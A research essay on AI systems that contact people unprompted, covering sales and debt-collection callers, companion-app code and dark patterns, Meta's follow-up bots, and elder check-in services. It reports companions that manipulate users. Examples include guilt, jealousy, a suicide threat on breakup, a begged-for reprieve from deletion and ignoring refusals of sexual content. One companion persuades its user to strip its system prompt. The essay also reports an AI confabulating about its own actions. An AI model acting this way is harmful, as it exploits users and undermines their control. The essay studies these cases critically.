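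A Marketing Science Institute webinar (MSI, 2026) presented an AI model that follows a live sales call and advises when to give up. The researchers evaluated it on 11,627 first-contact calls by 79 human salespeople at a European telecom company, who were trying to sell customers other services such as energy. They estimated that stopping sooner would cut the time spent on failed calls by 54% and raise expected sales by 37%. People who weren't going to buy would get shorter calls, but the extra sales depend on using the saved time for more calls, so the campaign would interrupt more people overall.

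Few of these experiments test strictly cold outreach. The customers offered a loan renewal, the truck drivers and the telecom customers all had some earlier connection with the business that called them. Strangers would have less reason to listen and less to lose by hanging up, so calls to a purchased list of numbers would probably succeed less often.

### Collecting debts

Debt collection is a harder test of persuasion, because the borrower has to give something up. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a large Chinese online lender that used both AI and human callers. The AI callers could understand speech and answer questions, but the lender was still upgrading them in 2021, so they too predate current models.

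Each month the lender randomly selected 10% of newly overdue debts above 300 yuan (about $42). Humans made the calls for half of these debts, and AI made them for the other half until humans took over after the fifth day. By day five, the share of the overdue amount repaid was 12 percentage points lower in the AI group. The gap shrank to 2 points by day ten and 0.8 points by day thirty, then barely narrowed over the next eleven months. Borrowers called by the AI were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next twelve monthly payments. But when a borrower's first call came from an inexperienced human, repayments caught up within days.

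The lender left nearly all debts of 300 yuan or less permanently with the AI rather than a human caller, so Choi and colleagues also compared debts just below that line with debts just above it. The AI's shortfall reached 9 points after about a month and was still around 5 points after a year.

The difference seems to arise because people feel less obligation to a machine than to a person. In the first call each borrower answered, Choi and colleagues found that people were no quicker to hang up on the AI than on a human caller. But the AI's conversations were 31 seconds shorter, and the share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower. Those who did promise also kept their word less often, perhaps because breaking a promise to a machine is less unpleasant than breaking one to a person.

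*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports a very different result from two field experiments at a loan-collection firm. AI callers that did not disclose that they were AI collected 49% to 94% more than human workers when their instructions suited the case, meaning a friendly tone for borrowers with a minor delay and a negative one for those who were repeatedly late. With unsuitable instructions they did worse than humans, because they kept to the wrong emotion throughout. The lender in Choi's study may have had weaker software or a less suitable script. Either way, the persuasive power of AI callers varies across firms.

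The study's advice to managers includes using negative emotion strategically to increase compliance. People who repeatedly fall behind are plausibly those in the worst financial trouble, and a machine can speak harshly to all of them without emotional strain on anyone on its side of the call. The 49% to 94% figure measures payments, not any distress the calls cause.

It isn't clear whether repayment benefits the borrower. Choi's lender charged late fees of 0.1% of the overdue amount per day and reported the default after ninety days, which could restrict the borrower's access to credit and even to services such as ride-hailing. A call helps someone who had forgotten a bill, but it may lead another person to pay the lender first and go short on rent, and the repayment data look the same in both cases. The lender also rotated the numbers it called from so that borrowers could not block it,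 which suggests that many of them did not see the calls as helpful.

### Sales that may or may not help the buyer

The largest recent experiment comes closer to measuring what happens to customers. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested Javo, a sales agent made by Tannenbaum's own company, on 100 websites from May to September 2026. The sites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to see no agent, Javo, or another AI model in the same chat window. Twenty of the sites also had human sales staff as a comparison. Both AI agents introduced themselves as AI shopping assistants. On product pages, a greeting appeared after 25 seconds, at most once per visit.

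Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent (confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). Among visitors who chatted, 11.26% bought or booked something, about the same as the 11.20% with human staff, and each conversation cost 1.8% as much. The agents disclosed that they were AI, so the result shows that an openly artificial seller can now match people, at least with visitors who came to the site themselves. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the unprompted greeting, because visitors in the Javo group also had a chat button on every page. A version with the button but no greeting would have shown how much of the gain came from the greeting.

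Tannenbaum subtracted refunds and cancellations from revenue and reports that returns, complaints and unsupported product claims stayed within limits set in advance. Most sales experiments check less than this, but these checks are a minimum, because a customer who regrets buying a scented candle on impulse may still not return it. The extra revenue presumably came both from people who had a question answered and found the right sofa and from people who would have been better off buying nothing or buying elsewhere, and revenue per visitor doesn't separate the two.

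The training also encouraged the model to make sales. In one stage, developers trained it on pairs of replies from similar points in real conversations, teaching it to prefer the reply that came before progress, such as a stated intention to buy, over the one that came before the customer stalled or left. An honest "this won't fit in your hallway" would often be in the second group. Separate examples taught Javo not to invent discounts or product features and to hand over to a human on request, so the constraints prevent lies more reliably than they encourage unwelcome advice.

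*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes an experiment that would separate the buyer's interests from the seller's. In shops that consent, it would randomly give visitors a buyer-oriented agent, the same agent with an instruction to sell, or a specialised sales model, all with the same tools. It would measure revenue and count returns, complaints, unsupported claims and poor matches between customer and product. People who did not know which agent had written a reply would judge how accurate its advice was and how well it protected the buyer.

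The same approach would work for outbound calls and re-engagement messages, with a follow-up survey added. Most recipients of a sales call buy nothing, so measures based on purchases don't show how the call affected them. A week later, the firm could phone or text a small random sample of recipients, with their permission, and ask whether the call had been worth answering. It could also include a group that had received no call, and compare what the two groups had bought, what they had paid and whether they were satisfied. The results would let the firm estimate *L*, the loss from unwanted contact, which every objective described above either omits or counts only when it harms the sender.

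## What inspection of apps and code shows

If a company leaves the recipient's loss out of its calculations, it does so in program code, an instruction to the model, a default setting, or guidelines for the people who rate its messages. Researchers and journalists have looked in all four places. Inspection can show a system's rules and defaults, and sometimes what its makers intended, before anyone receives a message. It can't show how many messages the system sends in practice or how people react to them. Users' diaries are better evidence for both.

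Feng and colleagues have done the closest reading of code. In October 2026 they ran eight searches on GitHub, where developers publish their software, and added projects they had found through social media. They chose twelve of the 93 suitable projects. They mainly compare four companion systems (Psycheros, Miru, N.E.K.O and pulse) with four assistants (Leon, Sentient, OpenClaw and GAIA). The other four are Letta Code, whose makers present it as both a companion and an assistant, and three add-ons that need a host system, including dylan-heartbeat.

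The study sorted the projects by their developers' stated purpose and separately compared what the code did. Each observation cites particular lines of code, prompts or documentation. An AI coding agent drafted the records for three pilot projects, and two researchers checked them against the source. Nobody ran the programs, so the study shows what instructions a model gets but not whether it follows them.

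### What counts as a reason to write

Companions and assistants use much the same machinery to make contact. The difference is in what justifies a message.

The assistants are built to send only useful messages. Sentient has a model judge whether a suggestion is worth sending, given the time, the user's priorities and earlier suggestions, and then applies a threshold in code, much as in Horvitz's theory. The companions can also send messages purely for the sake of the relationship. N.E.K.O invites the user to play mini-games, and Miru's prompt presents a long silence or a message the user never answered as an occasion for a light greeting.

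The systems also differ in how they handle a user's absence. Miru's prompt suggests to the model that silence may signal restraint and that a long absence may signal coldness. While the app is running, it also adjusts numbers for its own mood and the user's estimated mood as the absence grows. Someone who is busy moving house could therefore come back to a companion that has attributed their silence to hurt feelings. In pulse, the length of the absence is used to stop the model from answering a week-old message as though the conversation had only paused. Most of the assistants use idle time for maintenance. Sentient, for example, removes duplicates and contradictions from its notes about the user.

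Some companions also keep a record of how they spend their time. At each heartbeat, pulse has the model choose between exploring, creating something, contacting the user and resting. Even if the model rests, the program saves a short note and includes it in later heartbeats, so the companion can mention what it "did" that afternoon. This invented daily life means the companion always has something to say, whereas a reminder has no further use once the task is done.

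A greeting doesn't need a practical purpose to be acceptable. Friends write without one, and some people install a companion because they want it to do the same. But a system that writes only when it has something useful to send has a reason to stay silent the rest of the time, and if the relationship alone can justify a message, the system needs some other limit.

### Who makes the final decision

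The table sets out how six of the projects handle contact. Dashes mark points on which Feng and colleagues describe no rule.

| System | Occasion for contact | What can stop a message | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miru (companion) | Long silence or an unanswered message | Code checks whether the user has just been active | The response goes into notes on the relationship |
| N.E.K.O (companion) | Invitation to a game, among others | Code pauses contact after a goodbye | Longer wait before the next game invitation |
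| dylan-heartbeat (companion add-on) | Set period of silence | Only the model, by writing a marker | – |
| Sentient (assistant) | Suggestion that a model rates as worthwhile | Code applies thresholds and quiet hours | – |
| GAIA (assistant) | Reminder or tracked task | Code checks the task's status; otherwise the model follows its prompt | Prompt asks the model not to repeat the offer |
| Leon (assistant) | Matters drawn from memory and context | Code applies waiting times | Fewer similar suggestions and a longer wait, if the model recognises the refusal |

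In Miru, N.E.K.O and Sentient, the model can propose a message, but the program can still block it. GAIA leaves more to the model. Its developers instruct the model to end a background run without notifying the user if the run started by mistake, but nothing in the code enforces that.

The add-on dylan-heartbeat goes furthest, because it sends any output that lacks the marker for silence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it wakes a model twenty times a day, and that the model chooses silence every time but omits the marker one time in twenty. The user would get one accidental message a day on average. If the program instead required a marker for sending, omitting the marker would produce silence.

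An unwanted message thus has a different cause in each design, as Feng and colleagues point out. In Miru or Sentient, the developer's checks missed a situation. In GAIA, the model didn't follow an instruction. In dylan-heartbeat, the software may have worked as its author intended. The remedies also differ. A developer can add a missing check in an afternoon, but an instruction that a model follows most of the time needs repeated testing.

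Whether a system is a companion or an assistant has little to do with how firmly it enforces silence. Two of the systems that block messages in code are companions, while GAIA, which has some of the strictest criteria for what counts as a good reason to write, relies on its prompt to enforce most of them.

### What becomes of a no

N.E.K.O's longer wait after a refusal is easy to understand, but it applies only to game invitations and ends after a set time. Leon's response to a refusal lasts longer and covers similar suggestions.

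Miru's notes on the relationship are more worrying, because Feng and colleagues found no code that shows them to the user. A person who says "not tonight" presumably wants a quiet evening, but a note of the remark could affect how the companion treats them for months, and they would have no chance to correct it.

Asking a system to forget something may not erase it either. When a fact changes, pulse and GAIA keep the old version alongside the new one. Leon first marks a record as deleted, then removes it permanently after a retention period. Ombre Brain, another of the add-ons, lets memories fade by a formula that protects emotionally intense ones, so a painful subject may stay available for later messages longer than a trivial one.

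Feng and colleagues recommend that developers store refusals as rules in the program and send nothing unless the model has explicitly decided to. Their sample is good evidence that the alternatives exist, but it is small and was chosen for variety, so it can't show how common they are. It also leaves out commercial products such as Replika, whose code is closed.

### People who set the timers themselves

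For the second part of their study, Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women aged 19 to 37 who had built or modified a companion. Nine of them described their companion as a romantic partner. Nine of the ten companions could write first. Seven set-ups woke the model on a schedule, and five let it monitor the user's activity or surroundings.

These women knew how the messages came about, often because they had set the timer themselves, but the messages still affected them. One had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion looked up the school's website without being asked, and she was moved that it had remembered. When asked whether it mattered that a program had triggered this, she said that "waking him up was programmed" but that what he did next was his own decision.

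Feng and colleagues conclude that people see autonomy where the software leaves a choice to the model. If that holds for someone who wrote the schedule, it probably holds more strongly for a customer who has never seen one. Such a customer may take a company's re-engagement message as a sign that the companion missed them. Reminding people that they are talking to an AI would do little to change this impression, since the participants already knew.

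People using these home-made systems tended to set limits after something had gone wrong. One participant restricted her companion to reading files after it had altered some on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. Another asked hers to delete and revise a forum post in which it had revealed her occupation. Afterwards it generally consulted her first, though this was an informal understanding.

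Users could also loosen limits at the companion's request. A third participant deleted much of her system prompt, the model's standing instructions, after the companion complained that the prompt was too controlling. She was free to do so, and she kept the right to step in when something failed. But a companion might also get quiet hours lifted by objecting to them, and a company could design a companion to do this.

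Some participants chose not to supervise everything. The woman whose companion had looked up the school went to great trouble to connect an email account so that the companion could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. She saw this as respecting its privacy. But the pen pals were real people who had never met her and were relying on her to notice if the correspondence turned strange.

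Feng and colleagues therefore propose "protective visibility". Users need not read a companion's diary, but they should always be able to inspect and correct both what the system has recorded about them and any action it takes outside the relationship, such as a purchase, a public post or a message to someone else. This division seems sensible, and it gives third parties some protection that a rule covering only the user's own data would not.

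The interviewees were committed enthusiasts, so the interviews can't show how an ordinary user feels about an unprompted message from an app. The researchers found the interviewees through public posts on a single social media platform and did not verify their accounts of their own systems.

### Commercial apps from the outside

Researchers can study an app without reading its code by using it and recording what it does. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues did this with Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026). They listed more than 130 companion apps in November 2025, then picked the five with the most users among those that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise the characters.

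For each app, one researcher followed a script on a factory-reset phone, first signing up, then exploring the free version, then paying for a subscription and going through the steps to cancel it. The researcher also left the app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours, noted any notifications, and reopened it. Two people independently annotated the recordings of the second and third rounds, then compared their annotations.

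They looked mainly for dark patterns, which they define as interface designs that benefit the designer and harm the user by distorting the user's choices or the information the user gets, whether or not the designer intended it. The counts fall into three groups.

| App | Information missing or misleading | Choices skewed or restricted | Other dark patterns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 |
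| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 |
| All five | 87 | 100 | 89 | 276 |

The annotators disagreed about 23 of the 276, mostly over when an ordinary marketing technique becomes manipulative. An app with more screens has more to annotate, so the totals don't rank apps by harm. Most of the patterns have nothing to do with unprompted contact. A typical one is a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny cross for declining.

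Rauh and colleagues class notifications that are on by default as a bad default, meaning a setting that takes the user's time or money or reduces their privacy unless they change it. They made five annotations of bad defaults and found bad defaults in every app, but these also included public profiles and the use of a paid chat model when free ones were available. Notifications therefore probably account for at most three of the five annotations, and the study doesn't support the claim that all companion apps turn them on by default.

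The app Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and turning them off meant changing at least four settings on two screens. Some came from characters or people the user had never talked to, and it was not always clear which senders were human. These messages resemble cold outreach inside an app, because the user has a relationship with the company but not with the supposed sender.

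Linky and Paradot also gave users virtual currency for turning on notifications. An opt-in is useful because it shows that a person wants the messages. A reward weakens that evidence, because some people may opt in only for the currency.

All five apps encouraged users to return regularly. Some gave a daily reward for logging in, some sent notifications, and some had the character express worry when the user had been away. Replika kept a "diary" of what the character had supposedly done and thought between visits, and Rauh and colleagues thought some entries steered users towards revealing more about themselves. The diary is a commercial counterpart to the notes in pulse. When the researchers wrote that they were going to delete the app, Nomi's character begged them to stay. That was one reply to one message, but it is consistent with De Freitas and colleagues' much larger set of farewells.

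Some users enjoy this kind of design. The researchers also searched 13,984 Google Play reviews of the apps and counted how many of the twenty closest matches for each behaviour were relevant. Human-like features came up more often in positive reviews than in negative ones. Because the count covers only the closest matches, it can't be used to estimate how many users feel either way.

The walk-throughs describe a new user's experience on an account registered as a man who wanted to talk to female characters. They can't show whether the messages become more frequent or more personal after six months. The findings date from late 2025, and apps of this kind change quickly.

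### Meta's rules for bots that write first

Internal documents sometimes show why a company built a feature, which code and screens don't reliably reveal. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on guidelines for Meta's AI Studio bots from Alignerr, a data-labelling firm that was helping Meta train the bots to send follow-up messages. According to Engadget, the guidelines said that the work, called Project Omni, would "provide value for users" as well as aid re-engagement and retention.

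According to The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention*, a bot could write only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and it had to stop if the person ignored the follow-up. Bots were to avoid controversial or emotional subjects unless the user had raised them. Freelancers simulated the messages and rated whether they were relevant, friendly and within the rules.

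Meta's rules are more restrained than Miru's in one respect, since Meta's bots stop after an unanswered message, while Miru is prompted to try again. Meta's bots also don't message people who tried a bot once and lost interest. But the condition for contact is recent activity, even if nothing has happened in the user's life. Judged by its trigger, such a message is a re-engagement message even when it asks a friendly question about film music.

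The published accounts leave it unclear whether the limit applies to each bot separately, in which case a person who has chatted with six characters could get six follow-ups. They also leave it unclear whether any reply counts as renewed interest. If it does, "no thanks" might allow another message later. The time window is uncertain too. BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged*, a reprint of TechCrunch's report, puts it at 14 days after the user starts a conversation. Under that rule, a long-running chat might eventually fall outside the window, whereas a regular user would always qualify under a rolling count of recent messages. The guidelines also don't show whether Meta enforced the limits in code or only trained the model to respect them.

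Meta confirmed the test to TechCrunch. According to heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request*, a spokesperson said that follow-ups would let people keep exploring topics that interested them and have more meaningful conversations. Meta's assurance that the bots write only to people who wrote first answers the worry about contacting strangers, but not the worry about motive, because the company would send the same message whether it wanted to help people explore a topic or keep them on the platform.

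It is unclear whether Meta ever released the feature generally. The company declined to tell Business Insider which parts were already public, and SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) reported on 3 July that it was uncertain whether users were receiving the messages. Some people probably received them. Scribe Wilcox's *how dr strange entered my dms*, a humorous first-person piece, describes Instagram characters sending follow-ups after a long spell of chatting, but a single piece like this can't show how many people got them or under what rules.

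Meta (2024) introduced AI Studio as a place where anyone could create an AI character. On 10 August 2026, the company updated that announcement to say that people could no longer create or edit characters there, but that existing characters and chats would stay active and move to its latest models. The update doesn't mention follow-up messages, so it is unclear whether the remaining characters can still message people first, or whether the 2025 limits apply to them.

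According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, users under 18 can chat only with Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and not with AI Studio characters. This should keep the characters from sending follow-up messages to teenagers whose age Meta knows.

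## What users and recipients report

Code and guidelines can show what a developer wants a message to do, but only recipients can report whether they were glad to get it. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed recipients and read excerpts from their chats, and some users have posted about messages that surprised them. A few describe an AI companion that would not leave them alone, while others look forward all week to a call from an AI system.

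### Companions that ask for more

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed sixteen people from seven countries who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Ten were still in that relationship. Thirteen also shared chat excerpts, which they chose in response to prompts about, for example, a bedtime conversation, so the researchers didn't have to rely only on those participants' memories of what the companion had written.

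Most of the pressure came in replies, while the user was already chatting, but these replies still show how companions behave when they take the initiative. One man told his companion that he felt a bit down, talked about it and felt better. The companion then asked him to describe the better feeling too. Another man's companion wrote, as he left for school, that it wanted to hear that night how everything had gone. A parent might say the same, but here the message also obliged him to return to the app.

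Some relationships became romantic because the AI suggested it. One woman's AI wrote an essay on a topic they had been discussing and added thanks to its "human partner". She asked what that meant, and it asked whether she would be willing. A man set up a scene with separate bedrooms, and his companion wrote itself into his bed.

Companions also claimed to have needs. When one participant complained that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it was worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he ended up comforting it.

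Two women objected to sexual messages from their AI companions, but neither could make them stop. When one told her companion "Stop. Don't do that," it apologised and then started again. The other argued with hers, which replied that sexuality was part of its nature. A refusal typed into the chat is only more input to the model, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the software turned it into a rule. In Replika reviews quoted in *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), people who had wanted a friend or emotional support were also surprised to get sexual messages, unrequested pictures and prompts to buy paid content.

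In the most serious case, a woman tried to break up with her AI companion, and it wrote that it would kill itself if she left. The threat frightened her so much that she is scared to try such a relationship again. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill figure from a book, so the threat may have been partly a faithful portrayal. That doesn't excuse it, because the woman didn't know the book.

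The clearest example of unprompted contact involves a woman who had both an AI companion and a human boyfriend. The companion reacted so jealously to the boyfriend that she began calling him her "boy best friend". When she visited his city, the companion sent notifications to her phone asking where she was and why she was with a person instead of with it. Unlike chat replies, notifications can appear outside the chat, for example on a phone lying between two people at dinner.

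Another woman suspected that the platform was behind her companion's occasional messages. She still thought the companion might need company more than she did, since it could only feel alive while talking to her. Like the women who had programmed their own companions' timers, she had a rough idea of how the messages came about but responded to them as signs of feeling anyway.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to users. They call the method "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interfaces that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. Their evidence that companions behave this way is better than their evidence that companies designed them to. Five of the sixteen participants had their relationship with a general assistant: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek. A model that has learned from human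 writing, including a lot of romantic fiction, could act like a jealous lover without any product manager having wanted it to. The commercial motive is easier to see in another app, where an angry companion would block a woman and she would use up her free daily messages winning it back, then have to pay for more.

The same interviews contain happier accounts. A woman who felt lonely on a trip sent her companion a photo, and it pretended to know a good restaurant nearby. She knew it had made this up but still felt better. Another woman was touched when her companion mentioned a small detail from days before.

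Chen and Hiniker recruited through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and approached some people who had posted about their companions. Participants also chose which excerpts to share. The study therefore shows that these things happen on several platforms, but not how many users experience them.

### Check-in calls in South Korea

CareCall, a chatbot made by the South Korean company NAVER, phones people who live alone once or twice a week and chats for two or three minutes about meals, sleep, health and going out. Municipalities enrol people whom their care officers recommend, with the person's consent. The service grew out of public concern about "lonely deaths", in which someone dies at home with nobody there. It had about 30,000 users by March 2025, according to Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression*.

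For *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI*, Jo, Epstein and colleagues (2023) observed focus groups with fourteen users in Seoul, all in their fifties or sixties. They also interviewed five of these users, five of the operators who monitored the calls, and ten developers. Several users liked the calls because they had hardly anyone else to talk to. One, who had lost a job the year before, was pleased to be asked about their health, even by a machine.

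Some also preferred the AI because it was easier to refuse. One participant, who had depression, felt uncomfortable turning down friends who rang to suggest dinner, but not turning down the AI. Another felt sorry for a public health officer who had to make check-up calls at the weekend. People's weaker sense of obligation to a machine is a relief for somebody who dreads letting a friend down, but it cost the lender money in the Chinese debt-collection study.

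Companion apps give up this advantage when their characters claim to be lonely or hurt. NAVER's developers, by contrast, trained their model to avoid phrases in which it acted as though it were the user's child. They also tried to stop it from promising things it couldn't do, after an early version kept inviting people to go hiking or to a karaoke bar.

The developers recalled that the system had told someone to stay healthy to avoid burdening their family, and had congratulated a person who felt unwell. Operators winced at recordings in which it kept asking people with severe back pain whether they had taken a walk. Users noticed that it forgot what they had told it last time, and some said this made it seem like a stranger.

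The calls also led users to ask CareCall for help it couldn't give, such as free lunches, fridge repairs, and someone to go with them to the doctor. In some municipalities, care officers heard the recordings and could arrange the lunches. In Seoul, the operators were part-time workers with no power over social services, so they could only sympathise and pass the requests on. A service that asks people how they are should have someone who can act on the answers.

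NAVER later added a memory that stores notes on health, meals, sleep, places visited and pets. In *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure*, Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024) compared 1,252 calls from 66 people whose version had the memory and 81 whose version did not, and interviewed nine of the 66. People with the memory version gave more detail about their health, and they reacted more warmly as the remembered topics came up more often. But people with chronic conditions grew tired of hearing about them every week, and some worried about privacy. The calls came from the ordinary service, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

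Kang and colleagues tested 80 people with dementia, whose average age was 80, before and after 63 calls over 31 weeks. Their median score on a 15-point depression scale fell from 8.5 to 6, and their median memory score rose from 3 to 4 out of 10. Attention and language didn't change overall, though the men's attention scores got worse. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the calls caused these changes. People may have enrolled at a low point, and they may have done better on the memory test because they had taken it before.

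The positive reports from Seoul also warrant caution. The focus groups included only people who had missed no more than a week of calls over at least two months, which excluded anyone who hung up or dropped out. Some of the researchers worked for NAVER. For most of these users, the AI supplemented calls from human officers, and people might respond less favorably to a service that replaced the human calls.

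### A robot that starts the conversation

New York State's Office for the Aging gives isolated older people a tabletop robot called ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics. The robot turns towards anyone who enters the room and uses a camera and microphone to decide when to suggest a chat, a game or a glass of water. By March 2026 the office had placed about 750 of the roughly 900 robots it had acquired, according to Hoodline (2026).

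The programme is best known for a 95% figure, which has been reported in two ways. In WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023), Greg Olsen, who runs the office, spoke of a 95% reduction in loneliness. According to Fortune (2023), 95% of users reported feeling less lonely. The second version is far more plausible, and a much smaller claim, because it counts anyone who feels even slightly less lonely. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) adds that the figure came from 107 people who had lived with the robot for at least thirty days.

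A survey of ElliQ users covered fifteen programmes in the United States and Canada. Of 278 users approached, 173 answered, and 80% of those agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot there. Depending on how the other 105 would have answered, the share among all 278 could be anywhere from about 50% to about 87%. The people who answered had also used the robot on more days than those who didn't. ElliQ itself asked the questions, which may have made it awkward for users who had grown fond of it to answer negatively. Employees of Intuition Robotics, including a founder of the company, co-wrote the paper.

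Broadbent and colleagues report that some people were surprised or annoyed by a robot that prompted them several times a day, and found that the robot suits people who live alone and don't consider themselves socially active. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* describes other studies in which older adults called such robots intrusive, patronising or too talkative, and some felt that the prompts threatened their independence. Trials of companion robots have had both positive and null results.

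WAMC interviewed two users of the ElliQ robot who had contrasting experiences. One, who already had an active life, had ElliQ read poetry to her. Through it she also found a Facebook group of other owners, and she hoped to organise gatherings with them. The other used a wheelchair, disliked the building she had moved into, and skipped bingo night to stay home and talk to the robot. She might well have reported feeling less lonely in a survey. Allison Marziliano, who studies loneliness in older adults, warned in the same report that a robot could harm the social life of somebody who is extremely lonely.

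New York's programme excludes people with dementia, and caregivers help judge whether the robot is a good match. In Seoul, Kang and colleagues enrolled people with dementia after getting consent from a caregiver or, where there was none, after staff had checked that the person understood. Both approaches are defensible, since automated phone calls twice a week are less demanding than a robot that sits on the table and speaks up several times a day.

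### What people say they want

Surveys of the general public find more tolerance for initiative than the complaints above might suggest. In *May I Interrupt?*, participants rated eight scenarios in which a smart speaker starts a conversation. Their ratings were surprisingly positive, though they raised privacy concerns. For *Exploring User Expectations of Proactive AI Systems*, Meurisch, Müller and colleagues collected 3,168 responses from 272 people during their daily lives. According to a later paper, *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), these people wanted initiative balanced with control and openness about what the system was doing, and their expectations varied with personality and background.

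That 2025 paper proposes that even competent help may put people off because an offer made before anyone has asked can imply that the person couldn't have managed alone. This would explain why the word "patronising" comes up in relation to older people and robots. It would also mean that people can resent a reminder even when it is accurate and well timed.

Scenarios are a weak guide to what people will accept once they live with a system, though. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined when people wanted an AI to draft something for them unprompted. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but in the choices they actually made, urgency hardly mattered, and the effort of writing did. A system built on what people said did worse than simple rules that ignored their opinions. This is a reason not to rely on a settings page alone to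 learn what somebody wants, but people can still be given a way to say no, since a refusal is a decision and doesn't depend on understanding one's own preferences.

Simulated participants are no substitute for real ones. *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025) used language models to play the participants in ten earlier studies of assistants, including one in which Zargham and colleagues had shown people storyboards of voice assistants that speak up unprompted. It reports larger discrepancies between simulated and real responses in awkward cases, when the assistant warned of a health risk or stepped into a disagreement. A real participant had pointed out that correcting people mid-conversation can be useful but can also hurt their feelings.

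Field tests are better but small. Wei, Dingler and Kostakos modified a Google Home speaker so that it could start conversations and studied it with thirteen people for three weeks (*Understanding User Perceptions of Proactive Smart Speakers*).

### Messages nobody expected

In September 2024, ChatGPT users found new chats that seemed to begin with a message from the assistant. OpenAI's explanation, which Cubbins repeats from the site Futurism, was that ChatGPT had been trying to answer a message that failed to send and showed up blank, so its answer appeared to come first. OpenAI said it had fixed the fault. By this account, ChatGPT was replying to users, not contacting them unprompted, but users couldn't have known that from the screen.

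Similar reports appeared in December 2025. In one, the iPhone app showed a new chat in which ChatGPT offered help with "worldbuilding" and what-if scenarios. When the user asked about it, ChatGPT replied that it could not initiate contact and suggested that the system had been continuing an earlier thread. Cubbins thought the most likely cause was a bug, possibly the old one returning after an update, but by then ChatGPT also had scheduled tasks and a daily briefing, through which it could legitimately message users first.

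ChatGPT's denial is not evidence of what caused the message. A model can accurately report what triggered a message only if the software gives it that information, and otherwise it makes up a plausible explanation. The record has to come from the program that sent the message. Cubbins suggests a label such as "Triggered by Task", which would have immediately shown the user what caused the message and shown OpenAI which messages had no trigger.

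Widely shared complaints help identify faults but are a very poor measure of how common they are. A couple of hundred people upvoted or commented on one of these posts. In an app with 500 million users, a fault that hits one person in a million would give 500 people a screenshot to share, while a feature that mildly irritates a tenth of users might produce no viral post.

Strangers have even less context than users for judging an AI's message. In December 2025 the programmer Rob Pike, one of the creators of the Go programming language, received an unsolicited thank-you email from an agent in AI Village, a project in which AI models pursue open-ended goals with computers of their own. The email sold nothing, so it was about as mild as unsolicited messages get. But it fails the dropped-wallet test because it contained nothing he needed to know. People also value a thank-you letter partly because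 someone took the trouble to write it, and that reason is missing when an agent can thank ten thousand people in an afternoon.

Pike had no account with the project and so had no setting to change. The same was true of one home-made companion's pen pals. Its owner helped it write to them but didn't read the letters. In both cases, only the person running the agent could stop a message before it went out.

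### Telling someone else

Some systems contact a third person about the user. The services above do this in quite different ways.

| Service | What sets it off | Who decides | What the other person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CareCall in Seoul | Skipped meals, poor sleep, illness, signs of an emergency | An operator who can hear the recording | A call to the user, then a report to local care services if needed |
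| ElliQ | The user has mentioned pain or poor sleep | The user, when the robot offers to contact a relative | Contact from the robot, if the user accepts |
| ChatGPT account of a teenager, linked to a parent | Signs that the teenager may hurt themselves, including disordered eating | A small team of trained reviewers | A warning, without the conversation |

The offer from ElliQ that Newsday describes leaves the decision to the user, which works for backache but not for someone who has collapsed. In most municipalities that use CareCall, an officer also contacts anyone who has missed several calls in a row. That is a much better response to the possibility that something has happened than having the companion write again, as it does under Miru's prompt.

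Many CareCall users wanted more from the system. Several were afraid of dying alone, one after a stroke the year before, and hoped it would recognise an emergency and call for help. The developers refused to promise this because they were not confident that the system would catch every emergency. Operators did phone some users after learning from recordings that they had been in hospital.

The best test of alerts to parents comes from the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group known until this year as the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Brinsa summarises it in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. From 13 to 16 October 2026, researchers posed as 13-year-olds on four free ChatGPT accounts, one each in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada, all linked to a parent's account. On each account, they asked the same thirty questions about eating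 disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm.

The British and Irish parents received a warning within fifteen minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, but the American and Canadian parents received none in at least five days of checking. No parent was warned about eating disorders, although the researchers judged half of ChatGPT's first answers on that subject harmful. Across all subjects, they judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, and after they pressed ChatGPT for up to twenty more minutes, 98 of the 120 tests had produced a harmful answer. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the researchers' method isn't applied consistently across AI products.

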